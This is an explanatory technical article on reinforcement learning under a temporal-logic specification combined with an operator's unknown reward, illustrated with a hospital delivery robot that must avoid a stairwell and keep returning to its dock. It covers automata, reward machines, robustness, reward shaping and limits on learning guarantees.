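# Combining a temporal-logic specification with an unknown human reward

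## Two sources of instruction: fixed rules and an operator's wishes

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a machine learns, through trial and error, to choose actions that bring more of a numerical reward. Temporal logic, which comes from the verification of computer programs, is a notation for statements about how events unfold over time, such as that something never happens or that it keeps happening. Since the early 2010s, researchers have combined the two, using a formula to specify what a robot must and must not do and a reward to guide the rest of its behaviour. Combining them is hardest when the reward comes from a person and nobody has written it down.

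The example throughout is a delivery robot in a hospital. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a hospital pharmacy with a robot that can carry infusions for four departments at once. Suppose that, whoever is on shift, the robot must never enter the stairwell and must return to its dock again and again. Beyond these two rules, one operator cares about speed and another about quiet corridors. Hospital staff do differ in this way. The review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* summarises an ethnographic study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of an autonomous delivery robot in an internal medicine ward and an obstetrics unit. The two units differed in how far they accepted the robot and what benefit they saw in it. The internal medicine ward, where it interrupted the daily work, hardly tolerated it.

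### The environment, the policy and the reward

The usual model of the robot's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

The robot's state is its location and whether it is carrying a load. It picks up loads at the dock and delivers them to the nurses' station. Three routes connect the two: one step across the stairwell landing, two steps along the ward corridor past the patients' rooms, or three steps along a service corridor. The robot can also stand still. Every move succeeds in this toy hospital. In a more realistic model, a bed would sometimes block the robot and leave it where it was, and the transition probabilities would include the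 chance of this happening.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A run is the infinite sequence of states the robot visits when it follows a policy. The reward assigns a number to each state and action. The first operator gives a reward of 24 for each handover and nothing for anything else. The second also gives 24 per handover but subtracts 6 for each step the robot spends in the ward corridor.

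Adding up such numbers over an endless run can give infinity, so a policy needs some other score. The discounted reward shrinks each later payment by a further factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over the runs the policy may produce. With γ = 0.9, the reward for a handover fifty steps away counts for about 0.5% of its full value. The average reward is instead the long-run reward per step, which weights early and late steps equally.

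Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, argue that average reward suits unending tasks better than discounted reward. Discounting favours near-term gains, and setting γ very close to 1 to correct this makes learning slow and unstable. But Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a small change in the transition probabilities changes a policy's discounted reward only a little, and that standard algorithms converge when reward is discounted. Algorithms for average reward typically need the additional assumption that every state can be reached from every other under some policy.

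### The rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, plain statements that are true or false at each step. Three are enough for the hospital: *d*, the robot is at the dock; *s*, it is in the stairwell; *w*, it is in the ward corridor. A labelling function lists which of them hold in each state, and so turns a run into a sequence of labels. Formulas join the propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and four temporal operators:

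- X *d* ("next"): the robot is at the dock one step from now.
- F *d* ("eventually"): the robot is at the dock now or at some later step.
- G ¬*s* ("always"): at no step is the robot in the stairwell.
- ¬*w* U *d* ("until"): the robot does reach the dock, and it keeps out of the ward corridor up to that moment.

Operators nest, and the order matters. G F *d* means that at every step a visit to the dock still lies ahead, so the robot docks infinitely often. F G *d* means that from some step onwards it never leaves the dock. The robot's specification is

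φ = G ¬*s* ∧ G F *d*

Robot engineers regularly work with specifications that combine avoidance and patrolling. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) lists the two parts as the templates "avoid" and "patrol", and an earlier catalogue, *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), notes that they often go together.

G ¬*s* is a safety property, meaning that any run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens afterward can undo the violation. G F *d* is a liveness property, because any finite history can be continued in a way that satisfies it. An observer can therefore detect a breach of the stairwell rule when it happens, but can never prove a breach of the docking rule in finite time from the sequence of labels alone. This is true even if a flat battery prevents the robot from returning,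 because the definition considers all possible sequences of labels, including those the robot cannot produce. An engineer who wants violations of the docking rule to be detectable must use a stronger rule, such as "return within fifty steps", which is a safety property.

### The automaton and the product

A formula about infinite sequences is awkward for a learner that sees one step at a time. The standard remedy is to translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels in order and tracks progress. Three states are enough for φ: *docked*, *away* and *failed*. From *docked* or *away*, the label "dock" leads to *docked*, "stairwell" leads to *failed*, and any other label leads to *away*. No label leads out of *failed*. The automaton accepts a run if the run visits the accepting state, *docked*, infinitely often. An automaton with this kind of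 acceptance rule is a Büchi automaton.

The product runs the hospital and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (*m*, *q*) of a hospital state and an automaton state. An action moves the first component with the hospital's own probabilities, and the second follows from the label of the place the robot has just entered:

P((*m*, *q*), *a*, (*m′*, *q′*)) = P(*m*, *a*, *m′*) if the label of *m′* takes *q* to *q′*, and 0 otherwise

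Suppose the robot goes out by the ward corridor and comes back through the stairwell. Leaving the load aside, the product passes through these states:

(dock, *docked*) → (ward corridor, first half, *away*) → (ward corridor, second half, *away*) → (nurses' station, *away*) → (stairwell, *failed*) → (dock, *failed*)

The robot starts and ends on the dock, so its position on a map of the building is the same at both moments, but its state in the product is different. If it had come back along the corridor, the last pair would have been (dock, *docked*) and the run would still be on course.

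The product is mainly useful for this built-in memory. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that must walk back and forth forever between a coffee room and an office. Halfway between them, the right direction depends on which room the robot visited last, so neither a policy nor a cost that depends only on its position can capture the task. An expert could add the missing memory by hand, but when the task is written as a formula, the automaton provides it. A policy that depends only on the current pair of position and automaton state is therefore a finite-memory policy in terms of position alone.

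Some formulas need more complex automata than the three-state one. Voloshin and colleagues use automata that may also jump between states without reading a label, and these jumps become extra actions for the policy to choose. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Svoreňová, Černá and Belta, 2013) uses Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition also specifies states that a run may visit only finitely often. The product construction is otherwise the same.

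### The problem

Write P(π ⊨ φ) for the probability that a run under policy π satisfies φ, and J(π) for the policy's discounted or average reward. The problem then reads:

1. Let Π* be the set of policies for which P(π ⊨ φ) is as high as any policy can make it.
2. Within Π*, find a policy with the highest J(π).

The reward in J is unknown when the engineers build the system. The learner may see each reward only after taking the step that earns it. Or it may have to infer the reward from the operator's feedback, such as a judgement that one delivery went better than another, without seeing any numbers. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) present *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* as the first paper on optimising an unknown criterion under a temporal-logic specification.

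The details of the two steps vary between versions of the problem. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) uses the discounted reward in the second step, while Kazemi and colleagues use the average reward. Svoreňová and colleagues are stricter in the first step, admitting only policies that satisfy the formula with probability one. In the second step, they minimise the average cost between consecutive visits to a place under surveillance, which for the hospital robot would be the average cost per return to the dock.

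The toy hospital example is small enough to solve by hand. The table compares the average reward per step of four routines, each repeated forever. A round trip takes four steps by the stairwell, six by the ward corridor and eight by the service corridor.

| Routine | Satisfies φ? | Operator who wants speed | Operator who wants quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked on the dock | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver through the stairwell | no | 6 | 6 |
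| Deliver along the ward corridor | yes | 4 | 0 |
| Deliver along the service corridor | yes | 3 | 3 |

A learner that follows only the reward takes the stairwell for either operator. If it must also satisfy the specification, the correct route is the ward corridor for the first operator and the service corridor for the second.

Much research on learning from formulas stops after the first step. Jothimurugan and colleagues define the task as finding a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a set of test environments for such methods, uses "optimal" in the same sense and sets the default reward to zero. By that standard, three of the four routines are equally good, including the one in which the robot never leaves its dock. The standard works for tasks such as "reach the green zone and avoid the blue one", where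 the formula describes the whole task, but it is inadequate when the formula only defines what is acceptable.

The ranking in the two steps is strict, which has severe consequences over an infinite run. Suppose the ward corridor has a slippery patch by the stairwell door, and on each round trip the robot has a one in a thousand chance of sliding through the door. The chance that it has kept out of the stairwell is about 37 per cent after a thousand trips, and zero over an endless run. Policies in Π* therefore cannot use the ward corridor as a regular route, however much the first operator values speed. If the service corridor had such a patch too, Π* would contain only policies that make no deliveries.

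A best policy may also not exist. Suppose an operator gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot waits at the nurses' station, and rewards are discounted. Any policy that satisfies φ must eventually leave for the dock, but leaving one step later would always earn slightly more. Waiting forever would earn the most, but it violates φ. Shah and colleagues note a different problem, which is that Π* itself may be empty in certain cases because no policy attains the highest probability of satisfaction.

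The two steps also describe only the policy at the end of learning. They do not cover whether the robot may enter the stairwell while it is still learning what its operator likes. Some methods guarantee much more than others about the robot's behavior during this period.

### Why not a single source?

A temporal-logic formula applies whatever the operator's reward is. An engineer might instead penalize the robot for entering the stairwell, but the right penalty depends on the operator's reward, which the engineer does not know. In the toy hospital, a penalty of *c* per stairwell step lowers the stairwell routine's average reward from 6 to 6 − *c*/2. To make that routine worse than the best permitted one, *c* must exceed 4 for the operator who wants speed and 6 for the one who wants quiet. For an operator who values speed in the same way but gives a reward of 240 per handover, *c* must exceed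 40.

Voloshin and colleagues argue more generally that real tasks contain both required and desirable goals, and that a single scalar cost erases the difference. In one of their examples, a packet can travel by two routes. On the first, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals the packet with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it alone. The aim is delivery without interference, so the second route is the right choice because the first never achieves this. Let *R* be the recurring cost once a packet has arrived and *S* the recurring cost once a hacker has stolen it. The first route then costs *R* on average and the second *pS* + (1 − *p*)*R*, which is lower only if *R* is greater than *S*, so the designer would have to assign arrival a higher cost than theft. Adding a cost for reading would avoid this, but a designer who knows to add it has already worked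 out the specification.

Putting everything into logic also fails. If the second operator's wish for quiet became the formula G ¬*w*, the robot could never use the ward corridor. On a night when a broken lift blocked the service corridor, it would deliver nothing, although the operator would have put up with some noise. Her wish is a matter of degree, and it may change by tomorrow. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued signals, can grade how well a run satisfies a formula, but this grade, called robustness, is defined by the formula rather than by her preferences.

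Usually, the specification covers fixed, non-negotiable requirements, and the reward covers whatever depends on the person and the occasion. Wen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where the rules about lanes and red lights belong in the specification, while the reward can capture operators' preferences that nobody considered when designing the controller. People decide where to draw this line, and they can move it. If the hospital made silence after ten o'clock a condition of running the robot, the night operator's preference would become part of the specification.

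## Rewards computed from the specification

A reinforcement learner needs a numerical reward after every step, but the specification φ is only true or false of an entire infinite run. An engineer therefore has to turn φ into a reward, ideally one for which the policy that earns the most is also the most likely to satisfy φ. This reward can come from the automaton's accepting states, from a more general device called a reward machine, or from a numerical score for the run.

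### Paying at the accepting states

A run satisfies φ exactly when the product visits *docked* infinitely often, so the obvious scheme rewards the robot whenever it is in an accepting state. (If the automaton marks transitions as accepting instead of states, the robot is rewarded for taking those transitions.) With an ordinary discount factor, however, the total reward depends on how soon and how frequently the robot docks, and neither affects whether the run satisfies φ.

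Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, remove most of this dependence by using two discount factors:

- In an accepting state, the robot receives 1 − γ_B, and everything later shrinks by the factor γ_B.
- In any other state, it receives nothing, and everything later shrinks by γ, which is much closer to 1.

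Steps away from the dock then cost almost nothing. A robot that starts on the dock and returns every *n* steps forever collects

V = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹)

Their experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, V is 1 for a robot that never leaves the dock, 0.995 for the six-step round trip by the ward corridor and 0.993 for the eight-step trip by the service corridor. A robot that enters the stairwell on its first trip gets 0.01.

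Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy's expected total reward approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as γ approaches 1, provided γ_B also approaches 1 but more slowly. A run that stops docking after *k* visits collects at most 1 − γ_Bᵏ, which shrinks to zero as γ_B approaches 1, while a run that docks forever still collects nearly 1. So when γ is above some threshold, the policy with the highest expected total also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Some earlier schemes lacked this guarantee. With certain rewards built from Rabin automata, the policy with the highest expected total could violate a formula that another policy satisfied with probability one.

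They tested the method on a simulated nursery robot that checks on a baby, returns to its charger and fetches an adult if the baby wakes. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. After 100,000 training episodes (single attempts, each followed by a reset of the simulation), the robot had learned the correct routes for both a sleeping and a waking baby.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and outputs reward according to its state. A formula about finite runs can be converted into one mechanically. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the usual version, which translates the formula into a deterministic automaton and gives a reward of 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. For the single task "reach the nurses' station, then the dock, and stay out of the stairwell", the machine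 needs four states: *outbound*, *returning*, *done* and *failed*. It gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches *done*.

An engineer can attach other rewards too, such as 0.2 for reaching the nurses' station, which makes it easy to reward behaviour the formula doesn't require. Suppose a machine for the endless docking rule gives a reward of 1 for every step in *docked*, and the learner maximises average reward. A parked robot receives 1 per step, while a robot delivering by the ward corridor receives one sixth. Both satisfy φ, so the machine has added a bias towards idleness that neither the rule nor the operator specified. Anyone who adds the operator's reward to this one will have to outweigh that bias. The scheme with two discount factors has a much smaller bias of the same kind (1 against 0.995).

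### Grading a run with robustness

Robustness, the grade that signal temporal logic assigns to a run, measures how far the run is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula, in units such as metres. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used robustness as a reward, with a variant of the logic in which time limits are optional. The main rules are:

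- "*f* is less than *c*" scores *c* − *f*.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over all time steps, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose the robot must at some point come within 1 metre of the dock and must always stay more than 0.5 metres from the stairwell door. It takes four measurements:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
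|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to dock (m) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Score for "near the dock" | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Distance to door (m) | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Score for "clear of the door" | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 |

"Eventually near the dock" scores 0.6, the largest value in its row. "Always clear of the door" scores 0.3, the smallest in its row. The whole formula scores the smaller of these, 0.3, so the run satisfies it with a margin of 30 centimetres. If the run had ended after step 2, the score would have been −1, because the robot was still a metre short. A true-or-false verdict would be the same for that shortened run and for one that ended five metres short.

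Li and colleagues compared robustness, used as a reward, with two hand-written rewards on a simulated arm with three joints. In one task, the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding obstacles. One hand-written reward gave 5 for the right order and penalties for mistakes, but the arm earned the 5 so rarely that it learned nothing useful. The other was based on distance, with weights they chose by systematic search. It did better, and robustness did better still. On a simpler task with one goal, the tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. They scored all the methods by robustness, which favours the one trained on it. But they also trained a real Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster, and with the robustness reward it succeeded in all ten trials. With the hand-written reward, it never learned when to open its gripper.

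Robustness has several weaknesses as a reward. It arrives only at the end of a run, and because it takes a minimum, it reflects only the worst part of the run, so the units matter. If one part of the formula is in metres and another in gripper positions from 0 to 100, the learner may optimize only one of them. Li and colleagues rescaled the parts by hand, and weighted versions of robustness make such scales explicit.

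Robustness also depends on history. A robot now 3 metres from the dock scores higher on "eventually near the dock" if it was within half a metre earlier than if it was never close. For this formula, the learner only needs to remember the best score so far. Nested operators with time windows can require remembering a long stretch of past measurements, which makes the state space very large. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) replaces these stored measurements with an automaton that has a clock. The learner remembers a list of automaton locations and clock readings, and the reward comes from the automaton's acceptance condition. A policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability one. In simulations, this method achieved higher satisfaction rates on long tasks than learning from robustness directly.

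They also give a reason not to maximise average robustness. A policy that scores +10 on 30% of its runs and −1 on the rest has a higher average (2.3) than one that always scores +0.5, but it breaks the rule on 70% of its runs.

### Why the reward is often sparse

Consider a corridor with a wall at one end, where the robot starts, and the dock *n* cells away. Before it has learned anything, the robot moves forwards or backwards at random with equal probability, except at the wall, where it can only move forwards. Let *e*ₖ be the average number of steps it takes to get from cell *k* to cell *k* + 1 for the first time. At the wall, *e*₀ = 1. Anywhere else, the robot takes one step, and half the time this step goes backwards and leaves it two cells to make up:

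*e*ₖ = 1 + ½(*e*ₖ₋₁ + *e*ₖ), so *e*ₖ = *e*ₖ₋₁ + 2 = 2*k* + 1

Adding these up from the wall to the dock gives 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*². The robot needs 100 steps on average to reach a dock 10 cells away, and 10,000 to reach one 100 cells away. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, only about 3 episodes in 1,000 reach the more distant dock. Every reward in the other episodes is zero, whether the robot nearly reached the dock or stayed by the wall, so the learner cannot use the rewards to distinguish them.

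An engineer who writes the reward by hand, as 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere, faces the same *n*² steps. For the formula F *d*, the automaton gives a reward at the same moment as the hand-written version, so deriving the reward from the formula gains nothing. The derivation helps when the task needs the automaton's memory, for example when the dock counts only after a visit to the nurses' station.

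Not every reward computed from a specification is sparse. For φ, a robot that starts on the dock receives its first reward at once. Rewards become rare when random behaviour seldom leads to acceptance, and longer formulas tend to make this worse. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) gives an example in which a cart with a pole hinged to its top must always stay below a speed limit, keep returning to a set region, and bring the pole's tip to two heights in order. The automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one of these transitions leads to a reward.

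### Adding hints without changing the best policy

The simplest remedy is to add a bonus for getting closer. But if the robot receives 1 for every step towards the dock and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect the bonus forever by pacing back and forth.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The engineer chooses a function Φ that gives each state a number, for example minus the distance to the dock, and adds the following to the reward for a step from state *x* to state *x′*:

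F(*x*, *x′*) = γΦ(*x′*) − Φ(*x*)

A step away from the dock now costs roughly what a step towards it earns. With γ = 0.99, moving from 10 cells away to 9 earns 1.09, and moving from 10 cells away to 11 costs 0.89. Over a whole run, the extra payments are

(γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)) + γ(γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)) + γ²(γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)) + …

Φ(x₁), Φ(x₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If Φ is bounded, only −Φ(x₀) remains. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

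The same argument works when the reward includes an operator's wishes. If *r*_φ is the specification-derived reward and *r*_op is the operator's reward, then

J(*r*_φ + *r*_op + F) = J(*r*_φ + *r*_op) − Φ(x₀)

This holds for any *r*_op, including one that nobody knows when the engineer chooses Φ. An engineer can therefore build hints about the dock into the robot without affecting what any future operator can get from it. But shaping also preserves faults, so if the sum *r*_φ + *r*_op gives the stairwell route the highest total reward, that route still ranks highest after shaping.

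The cancellation requires the γ in F to be the discount factor that the learner uses. In the accepting-state scheme, which has two discount factors, F must use the one that applies in *x*. If episodes end after a finite time, a term γᵀΦ(x_T) remains for the last state, so Φ must be zero there. Otherwise, the robot might gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

Φ must also contain useful information. Some methods compute it automatically from the states of a reward machine, but Adalat and Belardinelli point out that such a potential does not depend on the environment. In the corridor example, the automaton is in *away* the whole time, so Φ has the same value in every cell and the robot still needs its 10,000 steps. A potential based on distance would help, but someone would have to supply a map.

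### Changing the reward during training

Rewarding progress through the automaton without using a potential can change which policy is best. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an example in which a robot on a grid has 25 steps to collect an orange and a blue flag while avoiding a yellow one. Each flag it collects brings it one unit closer to acceptance and earns a reward of 1, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. One policy collects the blue flag in 10 steps and never reaches the orange one, for a discounted return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. Another completes the task by collecting the orange flag after 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later, but its return is lower, at 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34.

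Adding a small penalty for each step without progress makes things worse. The highest-scoring of the three policies compared is then the one that sends the agent straight into the yellow flag, because this ends the episode and stops the penalties.

Kwon and colleagues adjust the reward during training. If too few episodes succeed, their algorithm raises the reward for progress that the current policy has not made. In the example, the reward for completing the task rises from 1 to 101, and the policy that collects both flags now scores 13.85 against 0.39. They prove that after enough adjustments, some policy that maximises the reward also gets as far through the task as any policy can.

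They tested this in four simulated domains, including a taxi and a running robot, with ten trials per method. Each domain had a deterministic version, a noisy version and a version in which the full task was impossible. Their method generally learned faster than reward machines with potential-based shaping, and its advantage was clearest on the impossible tasks, where success meant completing as many subtasks as possible. The exception was the noisy office, where two of the reward-machine methods did better. They suggest that their robot had settled on fetching coffee from the nearer machine, which made the rest of its route longer.

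For a robot with an unknown operator, multiplying the value of the last subtask by 100 has another drawback, because it changes how much of the operator's reward the robot would give up to complete that subtask. Potential-based shaping leaves this trade-off unchanged.

### Using gradients from a simulator

Bozkurt and colleagues keep the accepting-state reward and make it smooth. In their 2025 method, a proposition such as "the speed is below 10 metres per second" has a probability that rises gradually as the speed falls below the limit, instead of being simply true or false. The automaton then has a probability of being in each of its states, and the reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. If the simulator is differentiable, meaning it can compute how a small change in an action would alter what follows, the learner can calculate which way to adjust its actions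 to increase the reward.

A braking car illustrates the difference. The car starts at 10 metres per second and must stop in a parking area between 10 and 20 metres ahead. Any constant deceleration between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared stops it there. Outside this range, the ordinary reward is almost flat, and noisy estimates of its gradient can lead the learner in the wrong direction. Gradients computed by the simulator are much less noisy.

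The main experiments used the cart with its pole and three simulated walking robots, which had to keep their bodies above a minimum height, speed up and then stop. Each method ran with five random seeds for up to 100 million steps. On the cart, the two gradient-based learners exceeded a return of 0.8 out of 1 within 20 million steps. Of the two standard learners, SAC earned no meaningful reward with any seed after 100 million steps, and PPO failed with one seed. On the one-legged robot, PPO needed the full 100 million steps, while the gradient-based learners needed fewer than 20 million. The return only approximates the probability of satisfying the formula, so these figures are not measured success rates.

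With the ordinary reward, the gradient-based learners' performance collapsed, mostly to below that of the standard learners. The standard learners did no better with the smooth reward than with the ordinary one. Smoothing therefore helps only a learner that can use the gradients, which requires a differentiable simulator, and a hospital robot that learns on the ward does not have one.

The smooth reward also differs slightly from the true one. The authors derive an upper limit on this error that falls as the number of propositions in the formula rises, even though more propositions give more opportunities for error. In the proof, they consider only the chance that all the propositions are wrong at once, but a single wrong label, such as "at the dock", can be enough to trigger a reward. The actual error could therefore exceed the limit.

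### Monitors that pay for partial satisfaction

Adalat and Belardinelli instead give the learner a graded reward at every step. Their quantitative reward monitor assigns each proposition a value between 0 and 1 and combines these values with minimum and maximum rules similar to those used to compute robustness. It stores the smallest and largest values so far, so it can update the reward without waiting for the episode to end. Once the robot breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives zero reward or a penalty for the rest of the episode.

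They compared this monitor with a Boolean one, which pays only for full satisfaction, and with each environment's own hand-written reward. Their measure was the percentage of the task completed, averaged over training. It therefore reflects both how fast the robot learned and how well it ended up. These are five of the twelve environments:

| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
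|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in eleven of the twelve environments, though sometimes by less than one percentage point. The hand-written reward did best in nine of the environments. The monitors used only what the robot could observe, while some of the hand-written rewards used additional information.

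Giving propositions degrees of truth is also a form of reward design, because someone has to choose the scale. In the pole-balancing task, for example, "balanced" falls from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. On small grids, the number of moves to a goal could be misleading because it ignored obstacles, and a true-or-false signal was often simpler.

### Letting the automaton rank runs

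Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, avoid assigning rewards to automaton states at all. The name stands for reinforcement learning from automaton feedback, and the method follows a common way of learning from people, in which a person compares two runs and a program infers a reward from many such comparisons. Here, an automaton makes the comparisons. It scores a run as

score = *w*ₛ × (subtasks completed in order) − *w*_d × (distance to the next subtask)

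with *w*ₛ much larger than *w*_d. The program then fits a reward function that gives the higher-scoring run of each pair a higher total by at least a set margin. In the static version, it does this once, using random runs. In the dynamic version, it alternates between improving the policy and refitting the reward to new runs.

The experiments tested the method on four small grid worlds, where the robot had to gather items in a certain order, and on two larger tasks, one of which involved a warehouse robot with a 12-dimensional state. The baselines included a hand-written reward and a reward machine that gave 1 for each correct transition and −0.1 per step. The dynamic version was the most efficient in two of the grid worlds, and both versions beat all the baselines on the larger tasks.

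However, the comparison with the reward machine is not entirely fair. The score includes the distance to the next subtask, so the ranked runs contain information that the reward machine lacks. Some of the improvement may come from this information rather than from learning by comparison. Comparing against a reward machine with a distance-based potential would have been a better test.

Alinejad and colleagues also propose a version that scores runs using what a robot learned in a simpler environment. In one of the grid worlds, they scored 200 partial runs this way and let the robot continue 50 times from the end of each. It completed the task 94% of the time after high-scoring runs and 73% after low-scoring ones.

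The proof that the method finds a nearly optimal policy assumes that the learned reward totals are numerically close to the true ones on most runs. Comparisons alone cannot ensure this, because doubling every reward leaves every ranking unchanged. For the same reason, the learned reward has no natural scale for adding it to an operator's reward.

Shah and colleagues' cycle experience replay is another remedy for sparse rewards, designed for learning with a formula and a reward together.

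### What no reward can guarantee

Even a learner with unlimited time can end up with the wrong policy if the discount factor is too low. Suppose φ also requires the robot to visit the nurses' station again and again, so that the automaton accepts once per round trip. Let *p* be the chance per round trip that the robot slides into the stairwell from the ward corridor's slippery patch. The service corridor is safe. With the accepting-state reward, the ward corridor earns

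V = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ⁵(1 − *p*))

If *p* is one in 100,000 and the discount factors are again 0.99 and 0.99999, the ward corridor earns 0.9941 and the service corridor earns 0.9931. The ward corridor therefore earns more, although its probability of satisfying the specification is zero and the service corridor's is one.

The ranking is wrong whenever *p* is less than 1 − γ², which here is about one in 50,000. A γ closer to 1 would solve the problem in this hospital but fail in another where slips are even rarer. Bozkurt and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper that a threshold exists, but it depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Kazemi and colleagues' translation into average reward avoids the discount factor.

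Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that certain kinds of translation from LTL to rewards cannot exist if they must work without knowledge of the transition probabilities. They also prove that no learning algorithm can offer a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for safety specifications. With such a guarantee, the algorithm could calculate in advance how many steps it needs to find, with high probability, a policy close to the best.

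The slippery corridor shows why. Suppose one of two corridors is slippery, the learner does not know which, and it stops after a million trips. If the chance of slipping is one in 100 million per trip, the learner has at most about a 1% chance of ever seeing a slip. If it never sees one, it has no evidence about which corridor is slippery, yet one choice satisfies the rule with probability one and the other with probability zero. Raising the number of trips does not solve this, because the chance of slipping could always be smaller still.

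*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) identifies exactly which formulas avoid this problem. A PAC guarantee is possible only if the formula's truth can always be determined within a fixed number of steps. "Stay out of the stairwell for the first thousand steps" qualifies, but "never enter the stairwell" and "eventually reach the dock" do not. The result applies to any learning algorithm, whatever reward it uses. It is consistent with the convergence proof for the accepting-state reward, which shows that the learner eventually converges but doesn't bound how long that takes.

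Additional assumptions can restore a guarantee. If the engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a thousand, then about 4,600 trips without a slip are enough to rule out a slippery corridor with 99% confidence. The engineer can also use this lower bound to choose a suitable γ. If the engineer instead knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and the model is finite, they can compute which policies satisfy the formula with probability one without any learning. If every policy carries some risk, the learner still has to estimate how large each risk is.

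The engineer can also change the specification, either by limiting it to a single shift or by using discounted LTL, in which later events count for less. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward machine can translate discounted LTL formulas with a single discount factor exactly into discounted reward. The guarantee then covers a weaker rule, under which entering the stairwell a month from now may count for almost nothing.

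## Why an operator's reward is hard to model in advance

A program can compute a reward from the specification before the robot starts operating, but the operator's reward is hard to model that early. The engineer does not know what it depends on, and the operator may be unable to express it in words or numbers. Her actions are compatible with many different rewards, and the operator on the next shift may want something else.

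### What the reward depends on

A common model treats the reward for a run as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as the number of deliveries or the number of steps in the ward corridor:

R(run) = v₁ψ₁(run) + v₂ψ₂(run) + …

Learning then means estimating the weights v. If the operator is bothered by something not on the list, such as the robot passing one patient who sleeps badly, the learner will instead put weight on whichever listed feature coincides with it.

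The reward may also depend on history. Suppose an operator gives 24 per handover and tolerates the ward corridor on one trip, but not on two trips in a row. She subtracts 12 for each step in the ward corridor only if the previous trip also used it. In the long run, using the ward corridor every time earns (24 − 48)/6 = −4 per step, using the service corridor every time earns 3, and alternating between the two earns 48/14, or about 3.4. No reward based only on the robot's current state and action can rank alternating above both of the other routines, because the average for alternating would have to lie between theirs. The learner must therefore remember which route the last trip took. For a formula, the automaton provides this kind of memory, but an engineer who doesn't know the operator's reward can't tell what the robot should remember.

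Wen and colleagues assume that an operator may set the reward for unpredictable purposes and with "arbitrarily complicated structure", so the designer cannot guess it in advance. Research on passengers' comfort suggests that even simple wishes have some of this complexity. For *Comfort in Automated Driving*, Bellem (2017) had 72 people rate automated lane changes, accelerations and decelerations. Her thesis identifies acceleration as a key variable but not the only predictor of comfort, and the ratings depended on the manoeuvre. A weight estimated from lane changes may therefore be wrong for braking.

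### What the operator can say

The operator who wants quiet can easily say so, but to give the robot her reward she would have to say how much quiet matters to her, for example that one step in the ward corridor is as bad as losing a quarter of a delivery's value. Few people know their own preferences that precisely.

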